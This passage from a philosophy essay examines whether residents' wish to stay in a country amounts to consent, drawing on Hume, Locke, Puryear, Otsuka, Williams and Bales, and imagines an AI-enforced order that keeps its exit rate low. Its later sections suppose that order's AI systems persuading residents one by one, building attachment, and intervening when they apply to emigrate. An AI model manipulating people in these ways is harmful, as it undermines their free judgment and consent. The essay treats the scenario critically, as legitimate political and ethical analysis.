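Erez restricts the proposal in two relevant ways. He assumes that people may renounce their nationality only if they have or can get another, so that nobody becomes stateless. Most people born in the invented country might have no second nationality. He also thinks renunciation without emigration would be unrealistic in illiberal states, where foreigners may have few protected rights. Under an order that recorded every renunciation and controlled everyone's income, a resident would have to be very sure of those rights before she made her dissent public.

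Even where renunciation was safe, it would not release people from the law. Erez says that those who renounced might still have to obey it and pay taxes, because of fairness, a duty to support just institutions, or their ties to the society they live in. This answers the worry that his proposal would lead to anarchy, but it creates a problem for consent theorists. Klosko had raised the same problem against Michael Walzer, who suggested in 1970 that young men who refused conscription might become "resident aliens at home", but expected them to obey the law and help defend the country against destruction. Klosko argues that if people who have expressly refused to consent still owe these duties, the duties must come from something other than consent. If a political order claimed the same obedience from those who had renounced it and those who had not, it would be hard to explain what the others'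 consent had added.

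## Whether wanting to stay is enough for consent

Hume's examples are people who have nowhere to go, such as a peasant without savings and a passenger on a ship at sea. He does not say whether either wants to leave. Gallup's surveys show that most people don't want to leave their country. If they stay because they like where they live, a defender of the residence theory can say that the difficulty of leaving doesn't matter, since they would stay even if leaving were easy.

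This is probably the best answer anyone has given to Hume. It relies on an example from Locke's non-political writings.

### The man in the locked room

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke imagines that others carry a sleeping man into a room with "a Person he longs to see and speak with" and lock the door. The man wakes, is delighted to find this person there, and stays. Locke says he "stays willingly", although he could not have left.

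Locke was making a point about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that, for Locke, a person acts voluntarily when her own will causes what she does, but she is free only if she also has the power to do otherwise if she wills it. The man's will helps to keep him in the room, so he stays voluntarily. But he would still be there if he had willed to go, so Locke says he "is not at liberty not to stay".

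Hume's sleeping passenger is in a similar position. Other people put him aboard without asking him, and he wakes to find he cannot safely leave. But Locke says his man is glad to be there, while Hume doesn't say what the passenger wants. A passenger who had always wanted to go to sea might stay aboard as willingly as Locke's man stays in the room.

The passenger can leave by jumping, although he will drown, whereas the man in the room cannot get out at all. The passenger can also see the water, but Locke does not say whether his man has tried the door and found it locked. Knowing that one cannot leave may matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* discuss an objection by the Locke scholar Matthew Stuart, who doubts that a paralysed person who knows he cannot move can willingly refrain from moving. If Stuart is right, people who know they can never leave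 a country may be happy there, but they cannot decide to stay.

The most important difference is that Hume asks whether the passenger consents to the captain's authority, while nobody in Locke's room claims any authority. Whoever locked the door never appears, and the man stays to be with his friend.

### Staying without options and staying only because there are none

Simmons accepts part of this answer to Hume. According to Puryear, Simmons conceded in 2010 that a woman may still freely choose to spend the evening at home even if someone has secretly blocked her exits. He thinks consent usually fails to bind a person when she gives it *only because* she has no alternative, especially if others removed the alternatives to make her consent.

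Puryear builds his own test on this distinction. If a woman stays in a country only because she cannot leave, then she wants to leave and stays against her will. If she wants to stay, she is not there only because she cannot leave. He concludes that she stays voluntarily if and only if she wants to stay, whether or not she could have left. A critic who says that she stays voluntarily only if she could have left relies on the principle that nobody acts voluntarily unless they could have done otherwise, which many philosophers reject.

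For readers bothered by the lock, Puryear suggests leaving the door open and posting a guard outside who will lock it if the man tries to go. The man never tries, so the guard never does anything, and it is hard to see how the guard's presence could make the man's staying involuntary. The same would be true of guards at a closed border that nobody wanted to cross.

Locke might not have accepted this use of his example. Puryear says in a note that Locke distinguished the voluntary from the free, but that the two can be treated as equivalent here. Yet in the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that a conquered people have not consented until they are free to choose their government. By the definitions in his *Essay*, the man in the locked room stays voluntarily but is not free.

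The political philosopher Michael Otsuka had already used the locked room to defend tacit consent in his 2003 book *Libertarianism without Inequality*. According to Puryear, Otsuka contrasts the man in the room with a woman who climbs a tree to escape a flood. She chooses the tree, but only because the water is worse. People who find living in a country "positively attractive in absolute terms" are not like her.

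Puryear uses Otsuka's phrase alongside his own question of whether a person would stay if the door were unlocked, but the two can give different answers. Suppose that any life a person rates above 50 on the stay-or-leave formula's scale is attractive in itself. A man who rates life inside (*I*) at 80 and life outside (*O*) at 90, with an exit cost of 20, finds his home very attractive but would leave if moving were free. A woman with an *I* of 20 and an *O* of 10 would stay even if moving were free, but only because, like the woman in the tree, she prefers the less bad of two bad places. A defender of the invented order would need to know how residents rate their lives and whether they would still stay if moving were free, and the exit rate shows neither.

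Puryear guesses that fewer than ten per cent of people in the United States would rather be elsewhere. Gallup's figure for the United States and Canada in 2025 was 20 per cent, which still leaves a large majority who would not. Puryear also counts people who remain out of "just inertia" as wanting to stay, but someone who has never thought about emigrating doesn't obviously want to stay.

Puryear and Otsuka use the same example but disagree about existing states. Puryear thinks that democracies such as the United States already have most residents' consent. In a comment on *Libertarianism without inequality (5)* (2003), Bertram's blog post about Otsuka's book, Otsuka says that actual states "systematically violate" people's right not to be ruled without their consent.

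In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* (2006), Otsuka argues that people who refused every government would have to be able to acquire land and declare it independent, so that they had somewhere better to go than the sea. He admits that this would only weaken Hume's objection, because many people would find life alone much worse than life in society, however much land they had. People would also need a wide range of societies to choose from, which differed in politics, culture and how urban they were, and enough money to move easily and do well in several of them. He thinks we could infer only then that people stay because a society suits them and not out of resignation.

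A rich AI-enforced order could provide the money and perhaps the variety. But according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Otsuka's small societies would all be subject to a governing body that protected everyone's rights, and he bases that body's authority on the need to prevent chaos, not on consent. If an AI-enforced order took on this role, moving between the societies under it would not be a way of leaving it.

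Otsuka also accepts that if people were fully compensated for everything they would lose by leaving, including their friendships, they could make even a highly illiberal government legitimate by staying. Bertram (2004), in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, objects that we do not normally hold people to such drastic commitments. Bankruptcy and divorce laws, for example, release people from hopeless debts and bad marriages. On Otsuka's view, someone who joined a theocracy when young and later lost his faith could be punished for apostasy and would have no grounds for complaint.

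Otsuka replies that more serious commitments require better-informed consent. A patient who asks for euthanasia should meet a higher standard than one who agrees to a minor operation, and teenagers who want a marriage that rules out divorce would probably not meet the standard for that commitment. If this is right, consent to an order that nobody could ever repeal would have to meet a very high standard, and a woman who stays in her home town because she likes it there would hardly meet it.

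### Wanting the place and accepting its government

Even if most residents want to stay, they may not accept the government. Puryear says in a note that he is claiming only that people willingly remain, and not that they willingly accept the state's authority. His argument can be put like this:

1. A resident stays voluntarily if she wants to stay.
2. She knows, or should know, that staying counts as consent to the state's authority.
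3. Anyone who voluntarily does something that she knows, or should know, counts as consent has consented.
4. So a resident who wants to stay has consented.

This argument does not depend on what a resident thinks of the government. That is not a mistake, since people can consent to things they dislike, but it has strange results. Suppose a woman turns down a free ticket abroad because she wants to stay and organise resistance to the rulers. She wants to stay more than almost anyone else does, and she knows that officials count everyone who remains as having agreed. The argument implies that she has consented to the government, even though she stayed to overthrow it.

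Puryear could reply that step 2 doesn't apply to her, because only a decent state can make staying count as consent. But then the state would need a right to set terms for living in its territory before anyone consented by staying, and that right would have to come from something other than such consent.

The locked room has a similar problem once somebody in it claims authority. Suppose the owner pins up a notice saying that anyone who stays agrees to pay him a tenth of their income. The man reads it and willingly stays to talk to his friend, so by step 3 he owes the money. But he had no way to refuse, because he would still have been in the room if he had thought the terms outrageous. Puryear, by contrast, could have turned round when he read the sign outside the port terminal in Barbados. So even if a person can stay willingly in a place she cannot leave, it does not follow that she can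 accept an offer by staying there.

Simmons also objects that a state exploits people's vulnerability if it makes them choose between consenting and emigrating. Puryear compares this to rescuing someone from certain death on condition that she joins a criminal gang, and he agrees that she does not join voluntarily. But he thinks nobody exploits the man in the locked room, because the man is doing what he wants.

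That seems right about his staying, but not about his agreement to any terms attached to it. If the owner will let him see his friend only if he promises to obey, the man's affection for his friend gives the owner power over him. In the same way, the more people love their home, the more a government can demand for letting them remain there. A strong wish to stay can therefore make a resident's agreement less free.

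### When someone has produced the wish

Puryear allows one exception to his test. If the man's captors had brainwashed him into wanting to be in the room, he would not be staying voluntarily, even if he insisted that he was. Puryear suggests that this kind of manipulation "bypasses, short-circuits, or overrides" a person's reason, so she no longer responds properly to relevant considerations. For example, oppressive conditioning might stop someone from seeing her government's oppression as a reason to flee.

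He thinks that few if any residents of today's democracies are in this condition, at least in their attitudes to the state. American children pledge allegiance to the flag, sing the national anthem and learn to revere the country's founding documents, but he thinks this falls well short of the kind of manipulation that takes away freedom. He accepts that the exception may be a problem for the residence theory in oppressive dictatorships.

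His defence therefore depends on a factual claim about existing democracies that might not be true of an AI-enforced order. If such an order could make people want to stay by bypassing their reason, the remedies for Hume's objection would no longer help. The government could open the border, pay every fare and compensate every loss, and residents would still choose to stay. *I* would be greater than *O* for nearly everyone, but only because the order had raised *I* or lowered *O* by changing what people wanted or believed.

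The residents' happiness would not prove that the order had manipulated them, since it might have the power to do so and not use it. But a defender would have to show that it had not manipulated them, rather than assume that manipulation was rare, as Puryear does for democracies.

Puryear's exception may also be too narrow. It covers damage to a person's ability to respond to reasons, but a government can leave that ability intact and control which reasons she hears. Suppose a resident would leave tomorrow if she learned that no court had ever ruled against the rulers, but AI systems keep her from finding out. Her reasoning is sound, so the exception does not cover her. The knowledge condition may not help either, since it requires her to know only in general terms what she is consenting to.

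### Acceptance that power has produced

The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test that depends on who produced people's acceptance, not on whether they can still reason. Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that a state that claims authority over people, instead of merely treating them as enemies, owes each of them a justification. It cannot justify its power just by pointing out that it has power. His critical theory principle adds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance, as when a state drills them into it.

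Williams applies the principle to justifications of racial and sexual inequality. We can easily explain why the people who benefit from these justifications believe them. When the people who suffer from them believe them too, he thinks it is usually because of the power that the beliefs support.

If rulers can make people accept their rule whether or not it is justified, people's acceptance is no evidence that the rule is justified. Hume's argument about the peasant is similar. The peasant would have stayed whether he accepted the government or hated it, so his staying is no evidence that he accepted it. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, warns that people's willingness to accept a regime may be "an artefact of power". He reports that Williams would ask whether they would still accept it if they were not subject to force.

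Williams's principle and Puryear's exception cover different cases. If a foreign sect hypnotised people into loving their country, Puryear would say they were not staying voluntarily, but Williams's principle would not apply, because their own government had not produced that love. A state school that argued honestly for the constitution would not bypass anyone's reason, but because the state makes children attend, its power would at least help to produce their beliefs. Williams thought his principle was sound but admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power.

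The principle may also conflict with Williams's aim of deriving political standards from politics itself, particularly from the difference between ruling people and dominating them, as Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. For instance, people might hold false beliefs about rulers who do not dominate them.

If we apply the principle too broadly, no government will satisfy it. Every state influences how children grow up, and everyone's wishes have causes. A woman who grew up in Norway, with Norwegian parents and teachers, may well want to live there and think its government legitimate. If her upbringing meant that her consent didn't count, nobody could consent to the government of the country where they were born.

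One way to distinguish education from manipulation is to ask whether a person would keep a belief if she learned how she had acquired it. A pupil who learns that the state paid for her arithmetic lessons will still believe the arithmetic, because she can check it, but she will stop believing in famines abroad if she learns that her teachers were ordered to invent them. This test works well for ordinary propaganda. But a political order that could shape people's beliefs more deeply might also shape what they thought about being shaped, so that they could learn the whole story and feel grateful.

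Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, retells an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele that shows why a person's history matters. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, while Beth is happy but less industrious. The dean of their department hypnotises Beth, giving her the same values and habits as Ann. Their minds are now alike in the relevant ways, but most people would say that only Ann is autonomous, meaning she governs her own life. We could not tell the difference by asking them how they feel about their work.

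Mele distinguishes outside influences that merely cause a desire from those that compel a person to have it. As Bales interprets him, someone whose makers gave her a desire from the start is compelled to have it if she is practically unable to lose it. Growing up in Norway may cause a woman to want to live there, but she can still get tired of it. It would be different if she could not stop wanting to live there, whatever she learned and however badly the government treated her.

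This test would catch residents who were grateful for being manipulated, but it can't be the whole answer. Humans may be born with some desires they can't lose, such as those for food and warmth, and Bales thinks these don't threaten our autonomy because they are only part of a rich mental life. The test would also miss a resident who wants to stay because the order deceived her, if she would stop wanting to stay once she learned the truth.

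### Wants that adapt to the options

A government can also change what people want indirectly, by limiting what they can have and waiting for them to get used to it. A preference that a person forms by adjusting her wants to her options is called an adaptive preference. Schulz (2014), who cites work going back to Jon Elster in 1983, describes this as changing what one wants to suit the world instead of the other way around. The usual example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

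Locke's man in the locked room does not have an adaptive preference, because he longed to see his friend before anyone locked him in. Puryear relies on this when he imagines that the man would have entered the room of his own accord. Most residents of most countries are less like this man than like someone born in the room. She would have formed all her wishes there, so she would have no earlier ones to compare with her present ones.

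Suppose an AI-enforced order closed its border for thirty years. People stopped learning foreign languages, lost touch with relatives abroad and planned their futures within the country. The order then opened the border and offered everyone a free ticket, and one resident in a thousand left. The others might truly want to stay, but they might never have come to want this if the border had been open all along.

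Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are irrational. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some are, at least on the face of it, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For example, a man might want to emigrate to gain freedom. Once the border closes, he starts to say that real freedom is freedom from worry, which he already has at home. He believes he has what he always wanted because he has changed what he means by "freedom".

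Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. This seems right in ordinary life. A woman whose eyesight prevents her from becoming a pilot may come to love teaching, and that isn't foolish. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection. If we discounted every preference that people had adapted to their circumstances, we would disregard much of what everyone wants.

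Bruckner's defence supports a claim about what people have reason to do, which is different from whether they have consented. After thirty years, residents may have excellent reasons to stay where their friends and work are, and it would be wrong to treat them as dupes. But those reasons don't show they agreed to the authority of the government that closed the border.

It also matters who limited the options. The government took away its residents' option to emigrate, whereas nobody took flying away from the woman with poor eyesight. If the government then cited residents' wish to stay as proof of its authority, it would be relying on the effects of its own coercion. Williams's principle would rule this out even if each resident's preference was perfectly rational.

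### Minds made to be content

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, workers show babies from a servant caste some flowers and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature and not want to waste time on it. Bales uses this example to ask whether people would wrong future AI systems by designing them to want to serve humans, if those systems matter morally for their own sake.

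Bales removes most of the obvious objections. His AI servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work and never do anything immoral. They have wanted to serve from the beginning, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. They could leave at any time, but their exit rate would be zero because they have no desires unrelated to serving.

Bales argues that designing such servants would still impair their autonomy, because everything they want depends on what somebody else wants. One of them vacuums a room, for instance, because a human wants it clean. Bales compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the AI servants, she has at least some wishes of her own.

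Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza had earlier made a related argument about AI systems that would willingly give up their existence to satisfy a trivial human wish. As Bales reports, they thought such a system would lack self-respect, because it would not recognise that it matters as much as the people it serves. Bales thinks the same is true of any servant whose desires all depend on someone else's, even if nobody asks it to sacrifice itself. He adds that people who create such a mind for their own benefit treat it as a tool.

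Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve. One argument for this view is that the robots are no worse off, since they would never have existed without their desire to serve, and their lives are happy. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. For example, a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room should have let her choose, even if she ends up no worse off.

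Bales writes about autonomy, not political consent, but his servants are a clear counterexample to inferring consent from staying. They can leave, they want to stay, and they may know exactly how their makers will interpret this. But their makers could have designed them to be equally happy with any terms, so their staying is no evidence that the terms are fair or that they would have agreed to them independently.

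An order probably could not make human residents so single-minded. Bales notes that breeders have produced labradors that enjoy retrieving, partly because this is useful to hunters, but labradors still have plenty of desires that do not depend on what humans want. A resident brought up to love the order might also love chess, her sister and a good argument, and any of these might one day give her a reason to criticise the order. The fewer independent interests the order left its residents, the more they would resemble Bales's servants.

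Bales suspects that choosing someone's desires in advance need not damage her autonomy, if her makers have her own flourishing in mind and leave her substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. Good parents do something similar, and a defender of the order could say that it brings up its children in the same spirit. But an order that cited its low exit rate as proof of its right to rule would have a reason that parents lack to raise children who would never want to leave.

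It might also add designed minds to the population. If the invented country created ten million AI residents who mattered morally and loved living there, and 10,000 humans still left each year, the exit rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent even though no human had changed her mind.

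## How an order could produce the wish to stay

An AI-enforced order that made its residents want to stay might not gain their consent by doing so, but it would keep its exit rate low. Whether it could produce that wish is partly a question for psychology. Nobody has studied a population under such an order, so the evidence comes by analogy from experiments on much smaller matters, such as speed limits, art posters and opinions about British policy.

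The experiments suggest that an order might make people content by making departure difficult and letting them adjust, by arguing its case to them, or by making itself hard to part with when they try to go. Difficult departure is the most troubling for the residence theory, because it might produce contentment even if nobody intended it.

### Making peace with a country one cannot leave

In *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010), the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay report that people who read that their country would soon be hard to leave defended its existing arrangements more strongly, even on unrelated subjects such as relations between men and women. They found a similar effect in another experiment, which asked about the participants' university instead of their country.

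The Association for Psychological Science press release *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes an experiment with 28 Canadian women. Half read that leaving Canada would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read that Canadian men's starting salaries are 20 per cent higher than women's. The women who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the difference on a fault in Canadian society.

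Laurin's master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008), gives the full figures for a closely similar set of experiments. The two sets probably overlap, so they are best treated as one body of evidence. In one experiment, 28 women and 26 men rated two explanations of the pay gap on a scale from 1 to 9. Women who had read that Canada was hard to leave gave "genuine differences between men and women" an average of 5.2, compared with 3.1 among women who had read that leaving was easy. They also put less weight on unfairness in Canadian society, at 5.2 against 6.4, although that difference could more easily be chance. The men also believed what they read about emigration, but it did not change how they explained the gap.

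Laurin's explanation is that unfairness is most threatening to people who may suffer from it and can't leave, so they are the ones with a motive to explain it away. To test this against the simpler explanation that people assume a country must be fair if it is hard to leave, she asked 62 Canadian women to read that either Canada or Germany was hard to leave, and then to explain a pay gap in one of the two countries. Reading that Canada was hard to leave made them more forgiving of the Canadian gap, but reading the same about Germany had no reliable effect on how they explained the German one. Evidently they did not assume that any country that is hard to leave must be fair.

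These experiments are less alarming than they appear, because defending a country's arrangements is different from wanting to live there. Laurin gave the same news to a separate group, then measured how strongly they identified with Canada and what they thought of Canadians. Those who thought leaving would be hard scored almost exactly the same as those who thought it would be easy. The group was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the results suggest that people who feel stuck defend their country's arrangements without growing fonder of the country.

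An open border would not prevent the effect. The text participants read mentioned no wall or ban, and said only that people who wished to leave would find it increasingly difficult. Residents of the invented country might get the same impression from the price of housing abroad or from neighbouring states that refused them visas. In the press release, Laurin suggests that poverty could work this way, so the people a system treats worst might be the most motivated to defend it.

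The evidence on that last point is mostly against her. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, summarises a large 2013 study in which Brandt tested whether disadvantaged people see their society as more legitimate than others do. He used many years of data from the United States and data from countries around the world. On average, disadvantaged people saw their society as about as legitimate as others did, or less so.

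Gallup's surveys give a similar reason for caution, since the wish to emigrate is most common in sub-Saharan Africa, where few people could afford to leave. If being unable to leave reliably made people content, we would expect the wish to be rare there. But living conditions also differ between regions, so the adjustment may occur but be too weak to outweigh those differences.

Other experiments in this line of research have replicated badly. The same atlas lists *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, a 2005 experiment on how people defend a social system under threat. Kakimoto and colleagues could not find its predicted effects in Japan in 2026. A 2019 attempt with 497 participants did not reproduce *When Your World Must Be Defended*, which Kay co-wrote, and two attempts to reproduce *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality* also failed. None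 of these repeated the emigration experiments, which might still hold up. But samples of 28 and 62 people would be weak evidence for a claim about a whole population even if the other experiments had replicated well.

### Restrictions that seem permanent

People do not always make peace with restrictions. Sometimes they value a lost freedom more and resent whoever took it away, a tendency psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

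They first had 76 undergraduates read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read only this. Another also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, as they probably would. Students who were told the change was certain liked it more than those who had read only the recommendation. Students who were told it was likely seemed to like it less than the recommendation-only group, though that result was borderline. Both effects came from students who drove often. Those who rarely drove, and so had little to lose, hardly reacted.

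In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a plan to ban mobile phone use while driving. Participants who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them than other participants did. Those who thought officials might still vote it down said it mattered more, even when they had read that the chance was quite small. When the ban was in India, its certainty made no difference to how participants felt about using their own phones.

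If this holds for governments, AI enforcement could make people more resigned to their rulers than any human dictatorship has. Under a human dictator, subjects can always hope that he will die, lose a war or fall out with his generals. Even a slim hope of change might be enough to sustain their resentment. An order whose constitution nobody could amend, and whose enforcers never disobeyed, would remove most of that hope. Discussing the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East, Laurin and colleagues similarly suggest that citizens may rationalise a regime's actions while it seems permanent, and turn against it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen.

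An open border might therefore work against the rulers. Residents who can leave still have some freedom to refuse the government's rules, and a border that closes to some applicants but not others is the kind of uncertain restriction that provoked resentment in these experiments. Rulers who cared only about contentment might do better to close the border to everyone than to only some.

An order that restricts emigration might also do better not to draw attention to the restriction. In a later set of experiments, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were busy with other things. An order that let its treaties on emigration lapse one at a time might cause less resentment than one that announced a ban.

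### Choices that people cannot undo

Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert studied satisfaction more directly in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), asking why people like to keep their options open when doing so seems to make them less happy with what they choose. They quote Adam Smith's remark that all men "sooner or later, accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation".

In one experiment, 64 Harvard students took a free photography course. Each student photographed things that mattered to them at the university, made large prints of two pictures, and then had to give one up. Some could swap the print they had kept for the other one over the next few days, while the rest could not. Students who could not swap came to like their print more than those who could. Only one student asked to swap, so the option made the others who had it less satisfied even though they never used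 it. The difference was still roughly the same about a week after the swap period ended.

In that experiment, students knew in advance whether their choice was final, so those who could not change it might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert dealt with this by repeating the test with art posters. Sixty students ranked nine posters and then chose between the two they had put third and fourth. They learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their choice within a month. Fifteen minutes later, only those who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before.

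People do not expect this effect. In both experiments, some students were asked to predict how they would feel, and they expected the chance to change their minds to make no difference. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to another 89 students, two thirds said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges, which had left people less satisfied.

After exclusions, the main comparison in the photography experiment rested on only 25 students. Many participants in the poster experiment took home the poster they had ranked lower, which suggests they didn't feel strongly about either. They were also choosing between two things they liked. Someone who must choose between a government she hates and exile has a much harder adjustment to make.

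Even so, these results show how being unable to leave could make people content without anyone manipulating them. Suppose the invented country closes its border to stop an epidemic and never reopens it. The rulers publish no propaganda and don't interfere with the schools. Before the closure, most residents say they want to keep the right to leave. Ten years later, more of them say they are happy where they are, because they have stopped comparing their lives with lives elsewhere and started to notice what is good about their own.

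The rulers might then say that the residents had been wrong to object. In one sense the rulers would be right, because the residents had mispredicted how they would feel. But the residents would have adjusted in much the same way to somewhat worse rulers.

### Persuasion by machines

Instead of waiting for residents to adjust, an order could have its AI systems argue its case to each of them in private, and recent experiments suggest that the systems would be good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

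In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, ordinary online workers moved people's opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points.

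The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After that they managed 9.7 points, still about four points behind the AI.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims on average, compared with 37 when it wrote freely. Across all the conditions, the number of claims closely tracked how far people changed their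 minds.

This matters for whether such persuasion would count as engineered contentment. If an AI convinced a resident by telling her thirty true and relevant things about the government, it would have given her good reasons to approve of it, which need not be wrong. But inaccurate claims could also persuade, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A resident who came to approve of her government after many such conversations would therefore have trouble telling whether she had learned something or been misled.

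Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds and controls persuasive AI could tilt political contests by deciding which positions it argues for. In a country with several competing suppliers, a critic of the government could use one of their systems to make her case. If the order supplied the only systems, she would have to argue against them unaided. None of the 275 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues assessed individually did reliably better than the AI.

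### How long the effects last

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. AI had originally moved these people's opinions by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points remained at the follow-up. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

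Someone who doubts that an order can engineer contentment can point out that about six sevenths of the effect disappeared within a year, and conclude that no conversation of this kind could make anyone loyal for life. Someone more worried can answer that fifteen minutes of typing with a stranger still had a detectable effect many months later, and that an AI-enforced order could hold such a conversation with every resident every week.

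Much depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation had a lasting effect of two points and these effects accumulated, twenty conversations would move a person 40 points. But people may run out of new arguments to hear, learn to ignore the AI, or get annoyed with it. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, but a follow-up of this kind cannot show whether repeated effects would add up or be limited in one of these ways.

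Opinions about policy are also a poor model for loyalty. A person can change her mind about a tax in an evening because little else in her life depends on it. Her attitude to a government that once imprisoned her brother is likely to be much harder to change. A resident who is already fairly content might be easier to persuade, since she needs only enough reassurance to keep her from looking into the alternatives.

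### Attachment and the moment of leaving

The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient knows. In an AI-enforced order, a resident might have talked to the same AI system since childhood. It might have taught her to read, advised her about her marriage and kept her company when she was ill. If it told her that she would be lonely abroad, she would probably take that more seriously than the same warning in a government leaflet.

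She might also have nobody else to tell her otherwise. In her thesis, Laurin reviews research on couples which suggests that people who see few good alternatives to their partner are more committed to the relationship. Committed people in turn judge their partner's bad behaviour more kindly and hold more flattering illusions about them. Applying these findings to an AI system is a large extrapolation, and applying them to a government is a larger one. But if the same pattern held, a resident with few human friends could become more attached to the order's AI system, and more forgiving of the order, without the order treating her any better.

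An order could also use small obstacles to discourage people from leaving. Gilbert and Ebert observe that shops can afford to let customers return goods because most dissatisfied customers never do. Shops can reduce returns further by asking for the original tags or making people wait for refunds, while still advertising that anyone may bring things back. An order might likewise announce that everyone is free to go, then require three interviews, a form that expires after thirty days and a signature from each member of the family. A determined emigrant would still leave, but these requirements would stop people who were only fairly sure, which may include almost everyone on a bad day.

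Persuasion would be most useful at this point. The last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action rather than an opinion. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

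Participants also rated their partners afterwards, and they scored the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including arousing emotion, building from small commitments to larger ones, and making people expect to regret a refusal. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Some of this may be a halo effect, since people tend to think well of whoever convinced them.

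About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving. This would be a failure for an order that wanted lasting devotion, but it might not matter to one that only wanted to keep its exit rate down. People who leave a country usually make the decision on a particular day, so an AI that spoke to every applicant on the day she applied would only need to change her mind for long enough that she withdrew the form. If she applied again the next spring, it could speak to her again, and she might want to leave on and off for thirty years without ever going.

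Giving away part of a pound is a small decision, though, and people who plan to emigrate have often thought about the move for years. An AI that could raise a donation by 20 pence might have no influence on someone already preparing to leave.

### From an experiment to a lifetime

None of this shows that an order could keep a whole population loyal for decades. The longest follow-up lasted ten months. The participants were mostly students or paid volunteers who lived in free countries, could stop whenever they liked, and had no reason to fear the experimenters. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not choose to take part in such conversations may respond differently, and that it is hard to get anyone to type about politics for 14 minutes outside a paid survey. An order could force people to sit through these conversations, but that would itself be a restriction, and people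 might resent it.

People have continued to resent some real restrictions. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit*, an account of the emigration experiments, reports that when the Soviet Union refused exit visas to its Jewish citizens, many formed dissident groups and attacked the entire system. It suggests that Soviet repression may have been too dreadful to justify. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons also doubt that people would rationalise every restriction, even when it is certain, and give the example of a government suddenly announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Their results suggest another explanation for the Soviet case. The authorities let some Jews emigrate, so those they refused had good reason to think the answer might change.

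Experiments can also understate what an order could do. Researchers have one session with adults whose opinions are already formed, and ethical rules limit how much they can deceive participants. An order would have access to its residents from birth. It could try thousands of approaches, keep the ones that worked, and use AI systems more persuasive than any that exist now. After fifty years, few residents would remember living under any other order.

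How well this would work probably depends on what else residents could hear. In the experiments on persuasion, each participant heard one side. A resident who could ask a foreign AI system the same questions would get an equally fast and detailed case against the order, and the order would lose its advantage in the volume of argument. Letters from emigrants might be as persuasive in far fewer words, because she would know the writers. An order could block the foreign systems and intercept the letters, but if the border were open, visitors and returning travellers would tell her what she was missing, and the censorship would give her another reason for resentment.

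## What a low exit rate can and cannot show

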